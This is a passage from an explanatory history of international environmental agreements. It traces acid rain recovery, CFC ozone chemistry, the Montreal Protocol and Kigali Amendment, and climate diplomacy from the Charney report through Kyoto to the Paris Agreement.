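### Emissions and lakes today

European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 per cent or more since they peaked between about 1980 and 1990, and Grennfelt and colleagues report similar reductions in the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2015. China has also begun to cut its emissions, but emissions from India and several other countries were still rising in 2019.

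Lakes have recovered much more slowly than emissions have fallen, because decades of acid rain stripped calcium from the surrounding soils and weathering replaces it only gradually. In Norway, the area receiving more sulphur than ecosystems could tolerate was still growing in 1995, when it exceeded 110,000 square kilometres, even though European emissions had fallen by about 40 per cent by then. Many lakes and rivers have since become less acidic, and some of their plants and animals have returned. Norway and Sweden have kept fish alive in other lakes and rivers by adding lime to the water. Grennfelt and colleagues expect the effects of past emissions to last for decades more.

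## The ozone layer, 1974–2026

Sulphur dioxide usually comes down within days, so scientists could work out which countries were acidifying which lakes. CFCs stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, so no country can protect its own sky for long by cutting only its own emissions. CFCs therefore seem to pose a worse free-riding problem than acid rain, yet governments agreed binding limits on them thirteen years after the first warning, before anyone had firmly established that they were thinning the ozone layer.

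The first CFCs were introduced as nonpoisonous, nonflammable replacements for the dangerous gases in early refrigerators. Manufacturers later used CFCs to cool air, make foam, clean electronics and, above all, propel the contents of spray cans. Halons, related compounds that contain bromine, were used to put out fires. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use.

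### How a CFC molecule destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on what eventually happens to CFCs.

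1. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere and rain does not wash them out, so they can last for 40 to 150 years.
2. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen.
4. The chlorine monoxide formed in this way meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to attack more ozone.

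In symbols, the last two steps and their combined result are:

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$
$$\text{Net: } \mathrm{O + O_3 \rightarrow 2\,O_2}$$

Destroying ozone does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks and dissolves in rain. Gases that made up less than a billionth of the air could therefore damage the ozone layer.

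CFCs last so long that they would keep accumulating even if emissions stopped rising. Suppose the air holds 1,000 units of a CFC and loses 1 per cent of it a year, while factories and leaking equipment add 50 units a year. The stock grows by 40 units in the first year. If emissions fall by half, it still grows by 15. Emissions have to fall by 80 per cent to hold the stock steady.

The chemistry rested on laboratory measurements, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The danger to health was easier to explain. In 1971, during a debate about supersonic airliners, scientists had estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

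### Spray cans first

Americans reacted before their government did, soon cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. According to Sunstein, they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no great hardship. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and the industry argued that waiting another year for better evidence would do no harm. DuPont also promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

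In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public. The agency could therefore act without proof of actual harm, which judges had initially required for leaded petrol. The following year it banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential uses, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. Cheap substitutes were already on sale. Manufacturers switched to propane and butane, which cost less than CFCs, or to pumps and roll-ons. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays.

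The ban did not cover CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s they had largely offset the drop in CFCs used in aerosols.

### Europe resists and the forecasts fall

The European Community refused to follow the United States. Its members relied mostly on voluntary codes, and most of their citizens showed little interest. Industry warned that regulation would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. In Britain, the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, whose exports earned foreign currency. As American output fell, European companies came to dominate the market.

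The United States then lost interest too. President Reagan, who took office in 1981, was sceptical of new regulation, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes at about the same time. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew now. Forecasts of ozone loss were falling, which gave officials who wanted to wait for better science an argument for delay. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had forecast that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. As chemists revised the reaction rates in their models, the Academy lowered its forecast to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

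American policy changed again in 1983, after William Ruckelshaus took over the EPA. The United States asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols, which would cost Americans almost nothing because they had already banned them. The Europeans instead proposed a limit on production capacity, which would have cost them little because their factories had capacity to spare. Neither side would accept the other's plan. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

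### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the late 1950s. An American satellite had recorded similar values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors. Later satellite maps showed that the thinned area was as big as the United States.

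Molina and Rowland had not predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Their mechanism implied a gradual loss of a few per cent over the following century, mostly at heights of about 40 kilometres. The loss in the hole was much greater, and it occurred at around half that height and only in the Antarctic spring. Scientists soon proposed three competing explanations. Some thought chlorine was reacting on the surfaces of ice clouds. Others thought a change in the winds was bringing up air with little ozone. A third group thought intense solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone.

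The first group was right. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter, which allows clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from compounds that do not attack ozone into forms that destroy it once the sun returns in spring.

Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. In August and September 1987, American scientists flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the hole to measure its chemistry, and found that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. One of the clearest flights took place on 16 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, and the team announced its first results two weeks later. In March 1988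 a panel organised by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere.

The hole was certainly a focusing event. In one account that Sunstein quotes, it "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations. But although the hole is often given as the reason for the treaty, the negotiators had agreed to leave it out of their calculations because nobody could explain it, and the American government was already pressing for controls before the discovery. A 1986 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) gave them a firmer basis for controls. It found that continued growth in CFC emissions would cause large losses of ozone worldwide, whatever was happening over Antarctica. The hole probably did most to make ministers and voters pay attention to that finding.

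### What the United States expected to gain

When negotiations became serious in December 1986, the Reagan administration was divided. The EPA wanted deep cuts, while the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of new rules, was sceptical. The Senate voted 80 to 2 in favour of a prompt cut of at least half. The EPA estimated the costs and benefits to the United States.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | United States acting alone |
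|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The costs are the same in both columns because the United States would make the same cuts either way. Most of the benefits come from preventing skin cancer deaths, because regulators value each death avoided at a large sum. The EPA projected more than five million such deaths among Americans by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if production fell by half. It also projected that cataract cases would fall from 25 million to two million.

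These estimates cover nearly two centuries, and most of the people whose deaths they count had not yet been born. The value today of preventing those deaths depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. A benefit worth $3 million a century from now is worth about $414,000 today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only about $23,000 at 5 per cent. The EPA used a low rate and compared the treaty with an unlikely future in which governments let half the ozone layer disappear by 2100 without ever responding. However, the models left out the chemistry behind the Antarctic hole, so they may have understated the physical damage.

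Estimates of the deaths prevented vary greatly with the time span. Sunstein, building on a 1997 Canadian study, calculates that the treaty would prevent about 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060. The EPA expected it to prevent five million in the United States alone, but over a much longer period. Even without counting health benefits, the treaty's estimated benefits to fisheries, farming and materials were $459 billion, nearly twice its estimated cost of $235 billion.

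The EPA's figures are therefore unreliable as a forecast but quite good evidence that the United States stood to gain from acting. The EPA estimated the benefits of acting alone at 65 times the costs, so the benefits would still have exceeded the costs even if the agency had overstated them fiftyfold.

If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected ozone to fall by 15.7 per cent by 2050 with no controls anywhere, 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100 the expected loss was almost the same with no controls (50 per cent) as with American controls alone (49 per cent), because growing emissions from other countries would have outweighed the American cuts.

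### Did the figures decide American policy?

Sunstein argues that this calculation largely explains why the United States led the negotiations. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012), a sociologist of science, rejects that account and argues that the treaty came about despite the Reagan White House. According to Grundmann, officials at NASA, NOAA, the EPA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme formed a coalition with atmospheric scientists and outmanoeuvred their opponents. American CFC makers wanted their European competitors to face rules as strict as their own. In Europe, resistance weakened after the Green Party entered the West German parliament, and other European Community members outmanoeuvred Britain.

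The Greens entered parliament in 1983, but in 1987 the Community was still asking for only a freeze, so their influence must have been slow or indirect. The coalition matters more, because somebody had to propose deep cuts before economists could compare their costs and benefits. Edward Parson, whose 2003 history of the ozone negotiations is among the most detailed, likewise considers the persistence of activist American officials the most important reason for the size of the cut.

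But Grundmann goes too far in denying that the cost-benefit analysis was decisive. He relies on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who calls a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers a "major break" in the dispute. The study found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even using the industry's cost estimate. The officials who wanted a treaty had set the agenda, and the study helped them win over an administration that distrusted environmental regulation. Without such favourable figures, they might well have lost.

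### Did substitutes come before the treaty?

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that industry already had substitutes to sell. This is true for spray cans, but for refrigerators, foams and solvents it is less clear whether the substitutes came before the agreement. The changing positions of the two main producers help to clarify the order.

In 1986, after years of opposing new controls, DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC emissions, though it still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent danger. Sunstein attributes the American industry's shift that year to progress on safe substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont had a better chance of dominating a market for new chemicals than of winning back the old one. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to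 join, because otherwise CFC production would move to those that stayed out.

DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty and days after the NASA panel reported. Earlier that month its chairman had written to senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. ICI changed its position later. In 1987 the British government was still defending that position in the negotiations, but by the time governments met in London in 1990, ICI saw substitutes as a business opportunity. That year it opened a plant in Cheshire to make HFC-134a, a refrigerant that contains no chlorine.

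Parson's history supports the opposite view, that the treaty led producers to develop the substitutes. Chemists had known about the most promising molecules for years. DuPont had studied several in the late 1970s but shelved the work because they would cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to pay the difference. In 1986 the company said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created demand. Producers did not set up a joint programme to test the new compounds for toxicity until after the treaty had been agreed.

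Solvents are the clearest case. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards properly without CFC-113. In January 1988, four months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made partly from orange peel would do much of this cleaning. Other firms found that they could redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. None of these firms had looked very hard for alternatives before the treaty made CFCs scarcer and more expensive.

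On this evidence, DuPont knew in 1987 that substitutes were technically possible, but it could not yet supply most of them. Knowing this weakened its opposition, and the binding limits then gave companies a reason to invest. The 1978 aerosol ban had already begun the process in the United States by showing American producers that tighter rules might follow and leaving them with less CFC business to protect. Substitutes and the treaty thus helped to produce each other, although for most uses other than sprays, the treaty's effect on substitutes looks larger. Grundmann, who disagrees with Sunstein on much else, also dates the rapid spread of substitutes to the years after the agreement.

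### How the treaty works

More than sixty countries took part in the final meeting at Montreal, and 24 of them signed the treaty along with the European Community. The United States had proposed a cut of 95 per cent and the Community a freeze. They compromised on halving CFC use by the late 1990s, with a freeze on three halons from 1992. Based on the models available, this seemed likely to keep ozone loss small. Because those models left out the polar chemistry, it soon became clear that a 50 per cent cut was far too little. The treaty would have failed if governments had not been able to tighten it.

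The parties can tighten the Montreal Protocol in two ways. To regulate a new chemical, they must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. To speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they need only adopt an adjustment at one of their meetings, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992, industrial countries moved their own deadline to 1996.

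The limits apply to production and consumption, because nobody can meter the gas leaking from millions of refrigerators. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had to watch only a small number of factories and the customs records. Each limit covers a group of chemicals as a whole, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages ozone. A country that depended on CFCs for cleaning electronics could therefore keep using them for that purpose longer and make deeper cuts in sprays or foam.

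Trade measures protect these limits. Parties must not buy the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and after a few years they must not sell to those countries either. A country that stayed out could not take over the business that others were giving up, and if it made no CFCs of its own, it would lose its suppliers.

China and India objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty therefore gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals a ten-year delay, during which their use could grow to meet basic domestic needs. The delay did not satisfy China or India, which joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively, after the London meeting had created a Multilateral Fund through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. At a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, governments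 agreed a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Slightly more than half is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

Three expert panels, on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, report to the parties at least every four years. About 230 scientists from 30 countries prepared NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). The technology panel includes engineers from the companies that use the chemicals, and Parson gives the panel much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out. A government deciding whether to tighten a schedule could ask people who ran refrigeration or electronics plants what was feasible, and those people also took the answers back to their own firms.

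### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all production of CFCs, except as ingredients for other chemicals. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

Montzka's team used a form of bookkeeping. Scientists know roughly how much CFC-11 the atmosphere holds and how fast sunlight destroys it, so they can work out emissions from how quickly the total falls:

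$$\text{emissions} = \text{amount destroyed} + \text{change in the total}$$

If sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes of the gas in a year but the total in the air falls by only 30,000, then 70,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Some of that comes from old foam and refrigerators, which leak for decades. But those leaks should decline steadily, so a sustained increase in emissions pointed to new production.

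To find where the CFC-11 was coming from, researchers used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of eastern China. Concentrations spiked when the wind had crossed particular areas. By running weather models backwards, the team traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of additional emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Journalists and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers using illegal CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the substitutes.

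Chinese inspectors raided foam factories and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. NOAA's 2022 assessment found that at least half of the unexpected emissions could be traced to their source using the measurements. It was not clear whether all of them had stopped, because there are too few monitoring stations and nobody knows exactly how much CFC-11 is still leaking from old foam.

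The case shows that outsiders can catch cheating on this treaty without entering the country responsible. Negotiators of a nuclear test ban had that advantage only for explosions above ground. But the extra emissions had continued for about five years before anyone reported them, and researchers could trace them only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of Asia, Africa and South America have no such stations. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments discussed building some there but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries.

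### The Kigali Amendment

The first substitutes for CFCs included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less but still contain chlorine. The parties later began to phase these out as well, and manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain none. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so the treaty had helped to create a new problem for the climate. By 2016, world consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

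In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the ozone treaty to control HFCs. Governments agreed to do so in Kigali on 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night. Industrial countries must cut production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries, including India and several hot Gulf states, does not have to start until 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85 per cent. Some large chemical companies again supported the limits, having already patented the next generation of refrigerants.

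The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat expects the amendment to avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The 2100 figure is the top of the 2022 assessment's range of 0.3 to 0.5°C, and assumes that HFCs would otherwise have kept increasing. Cuts to CFCs and other ozone-depleting gases, many of which are also powerful greenhouse gases, avoid more warming in the near term. The 2022 assessment estimates that those cuts will avoid 0.5 to 1°C by mid-century, compared with an extreme case in which use grew by more than 3 per cent a year.

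The Kigali Amendment also has a verification problem. HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases, is mostly an unwanted by-product of making an HCFC. The 2022 assessment found HFC-23 emissions up to eight times larger than expected. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

### Recovery and its gaps

The amount of ozone-depleting gas in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*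 (2026), is due at the end of the year.

Single years are weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA and NASA attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. They estimate that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

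Ozone is increasing in the upper stratosphere, as expected. Models also predict a small recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, but measurements show no sign of it. Scientists may soon find such discrepancies harder to investigate because several satellite instruments that measure ozone and related gases at different heights are near the end of their lives. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

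The largest known gap in the rules is the exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments exempted them because experts estimated in the 1990s that only about 0.5 per cent of production escaped and expected the quantities to shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical losses at 3.6 per cent and reports that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Part of the growth comes from making the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs, and part from plastics used in electric car batteries.

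Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 at the present rate of leakage and at 0.5 per cent, then compared how much chlorine and bromine would remain in the stratosphere. Over the middle latitudes, the two would return to 1980 levels in 2066 at the lower rate and in 2073 at the present rate, with a range of 2072 to 2077. The result depends on uncertain forecasts of demand, especially for the new refrigerants. But much of the delay comes from one chemical, carbon tetrachloride, and governments already require companies to report how much of it they make.

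## Climate change, 1979–2026

Governments could control CFCs by watching a small number of factories. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every power station, car, boiler and steelworks that burns coal, oil or gas, so cutting it means changing where most of the world's energy comes from. Scientists clearly warned governments about carbon dioxide in 1979, five years after the paper on CFCs. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global emissions in 2025 were close to their highest level.

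### The Charney report and the summer of 1988

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth radiates towards space. In July 1979, at the request of the White House science office, the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight other scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to check the forecasts of warming. They concluded that if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, the most probable warming was near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C (quoted in *The Conversation*, *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*). The foreword to their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), explained that the oceans would delay visible warming, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

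Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so a simple formula gives the warming to expect from a smaller increase:

$$\Delta T = S \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and $C_0$ and $C$ are the amounts at the start and the end. Over the next forty years carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and the Earth warmed by about 0.66°C. With $S$ at 2.5°C, the formula gives 0.69°C. The match is partly luck, because other gases added to the warming, air pollution offset some of it and the oceans had not finished warming. But in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, still gave 3°C as its best estimate of $S$, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

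The warning had little political effect at first. In 1983 a National Academy committee accepted much the same science in a larger study, but saw reason for "caution, not panic" and recommended more research. In June 1988, during a record heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Congress he was 99 per cent confident that long-term warming was under way.

Days later, more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met in Toronto. The statement of the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) ranked the possible consequences of atmospheric change second only to those of global nuclear war. The participants expected warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C before the middle of the next century if greenhouse gases kept accumulating. They thought stabilising carbon dioxide in the air would require cutting emissions by more than 50 per cent, and they proposed a 20 per cent cut by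 2005 as a first step. Half of that first cut would come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing how countries produced it.

Governments responded quickly with statements. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the IPCC, and the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind". The following year the United States joined more than 70 countries in a declaration on climate change at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. According to the White House (1989), the United States agreed with other industrialised nations that carbon dioxide emissions should stabilise "as soon as possible". In 1990 the Second World Climate Conference's *Conference Statement* said that remaining uncertainties must not be a reason to postpone a response.

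Stronger evidence was not enough to bring emissions down. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. Yet emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

### Who had to cut under Kyoto

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, thirteen years after the Charney report. The Montreal Protocol also came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, but unlike the climate convention, it set limits. Sunstein attributes the convention's lack of limits to American resistance. The United States then became the first industrial country to ratify it. According to Hecht and Tirpak (1995), the convention's more immediate goal was to return emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the century.

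In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate a protocol with real limits for industrial countries. In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not accept limits that would seriously harm its economy, or that did not also bind developing countries in the same period. The second condition was stricter than the Montreal Protocol, which had given developing countries a ten-year delay.

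The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–12. The cut was 8 per cent for the European Union, 7 for the United States and 6 for Japan. Developing countries had no limits. They argued that industrial countries had caused the problem and grown rich doing so, and should cut first. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President Bush rejected it because it exempted China and India and would, in his view, damage the American economy.

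The treaty could not take effect until enough other countries ratified it, which gave those countries bargaining power. Barrett reports that Canada and Japan, worried that industry would move to the United States, insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. This credit kept more countries in the treaty but reduced what it required of them. Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force in 2005.

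Barrett compared each country's emissions cap with the change in its emissions by 2005. A negative gap between the two means that emissions were already below the cap.

| Country | Cap (% change from base year, usually 1990) | Actual change by 2005 (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +15 | +53.3 | 38.3 |
| Canada | −6 | +25.3 | 31.3 |
| Austria | −13 | +18.0 | 31.0 |
| New Zealand | 0 | +24.7 | 24.7 |
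| United States (did not ratify) | −7 | +16.3 | 23.3 |
| Japan | −6 | +6.9 | 12.9 |
| Germany | −21 | −18.4 | 2.6 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5 | −14.8 | −2.3 |
| Russia | 0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Ukraine | 0 | −54.7 | −54.7 |

Few of the countries below their caps had got there through climate policy. Industry in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, and Germany's emissions had fallen largely because East Germany's factories closed. The figures also leave out forests and other land use. Counting these would have moved Australia from 17.6 points above its cap to 3.5 points below.

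The final result looked better than the interim figures from 2005. Canada withdrew from the treaty in December 2011, when its environment minister said that meeting the cap would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign credits. All the other countries with caps complied, according to a 2016 analysis by Igor Shishlov and colleagues, though nine of them emitted more than their caps and had to buy credits. As a group, the parties beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but the target had required very little of them. Of the 2.4 billion tonnes, 2.2 billion were "hot air", Shishlov's term for the surplus that eastern European countries had received because their economies had already shrunk.

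The European Union went further, promising in 2007 to cut its emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries matched it. The others did not match it, but the EU passed its 20 per cent goal before the pandemic. The countries that had adopted the Toronto target as a voluntary pledge had all missed it. The EU had binding laws, including a cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and the 2008 recession also lowered its emissions.

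### A bargain and a loss

Sunstein argues that the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol because leaders in Washington saw it as a loss, while they saw the ozone treaty, with its expected net gain of more than $3.5 trillion, as a bargain. His estimates for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Billions of 1990 dollars | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of Kyoto | 12 | 96 |
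| Costs of Kyoto | 325 | 338 |
| Net | −313 | −242 |

By these figures, the United States would have borne nearly the whole cost. Including the money that eastern European countries would have made by selling their surplus permits cuts the world's net loss by about half. The benefits were small because Kyoto would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100. It left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and could not affect the carbon dioxide already in the air.

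The cost of the Kyoto Protocol to the United States was very uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer put it at $91 billion if every country could trade emissions permits and $852 billion if none could. Clinton's advisers expected petrol prices to rise by only 4 to 6 cents a gallon, while an industry-funded study forecast the loss of 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein considers the job-loss figure wildly inflated but notes that the study received a great deal of publicity.

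Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, disputes that such calculations drove the decision. He was a government official from 1992 to 2001 and recalls no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis that played a strong role. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, a president with close ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that was refusing to approve most environmental treaties. When one of his staff asked President Bush why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush answered that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw also thinks it is wrong to assess Kyoto's costs and benefits in isolation, because its supporters meant it as the first of several treaties, and developing countries were waiting to see whether rich ones would act.

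In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but think these estimates leave out the main reason to act, which is to insure against catastrophe. At the time, Orszag ran the Congressional Budget Office and Dinan advised on climate policy there. They point out that the estimates treat a small chance of catastrophe as a modest but certain loss. For example, a 2 per cent chance of losing a quarter of the world's income averages out to a 0.5 per cent loss, so paying 1 per cent to remove the risk looks wasteful. But people buy fire insurance on worse terms, and Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments could think about emissions in the same way.

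Sunstein seems to be right about the broad impression but not about the influence of precise figures, because the Senate voted five months before the treaty existed and Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000. Hostility to regulation cannot explain why every Democrat present voted with the Republicans. A better explanation is a shared belief that the treaty would cost Americans a lot and leave out their competitors.

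Other large emitters also had weak reasons to act alone. In the estimates that Orszag and Dinan reproduce, warming of 2.5°C would cost the United States 0.45 per cent of its income and China 0.22 per cent, while Russia would gain. India would lose 4.93 per cent but was too poor to pay for large cuts. Western Europe, which pressed hardest for a treaty, stood to lose 2.83 per cent. These figures are old and probably too low, but they indicate what governments thought they had to lose when they negotiated.

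### Organised doubt

In 1989 oil, coal, car and power companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. It told journalists and politicians that scientists did not know whether people were warming the climate. In a 1995 draft, its technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to persuade the public that climate science was uncertain. Since the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists had been forecasting about 0.2°C of warming per decade. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared those forecasts with later temperatures and found most accurate.

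These documents are good evidence of what the companies knew and intended, but it is harder to measure what their campaign achieved. One direct sign is a 2001 briefing note for a meeting with the coalition. In it, the State Department advised an official to say that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you", though that may have been flattery.

In a 2017 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. That message alone greatly increased belief in the consensus, but it had almost no effect on participants who also saw a misleading petition denying that scientists agree. The experiment measured beliefs a few minutes later and did not test whether the messages affected votes.

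Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied a bill to cap American emissions that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. They used share prices to estimate which firms would gain or lose from the bill, then related those gains and losses to the firms' lobbying. They concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. This is the best available estimate of industry's effect on a single climate bill, but it covers all lobbying, most of which was probably about money rather than science.

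Industry's advertisements against Kyoto also relied heavily on the treaty's exemptions. Their slogan was "It's not global and it won't work", much the same argument the Senate made. Organised efforts to spread doubt probably delayed American action by making a costly decision easier to postpone. They do not explain why China and India also refused limits, or why Canada accepted one and then ignored it.

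### What the Paris Agreement requires

By 2015 most governments had given up on negotiating caps on each other's emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. The shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its binding duties are mostly about procedure. Every party must

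- submit a new target every five years,
- report its emissions and its progress, and
- take domestic measures with the aim of meeting its target.

The Paris Agreement requires rich countries to provide money to poorer ones but does not fix how much each owes. No country has a legal duty to hit its emissions target. In the last hours of the talks, American officials noticed that a sentence on rich countries' targets contained "shall" where they had expected "should". They insisted on the weaker word because a binding target would have needed the Senate's approval. A committee can look into missed reports but cannot punish anyone, and the agreement has no trade measures. Its designers hoped that publicity and repeated rounds of pledges would lead governments to promise more over time.

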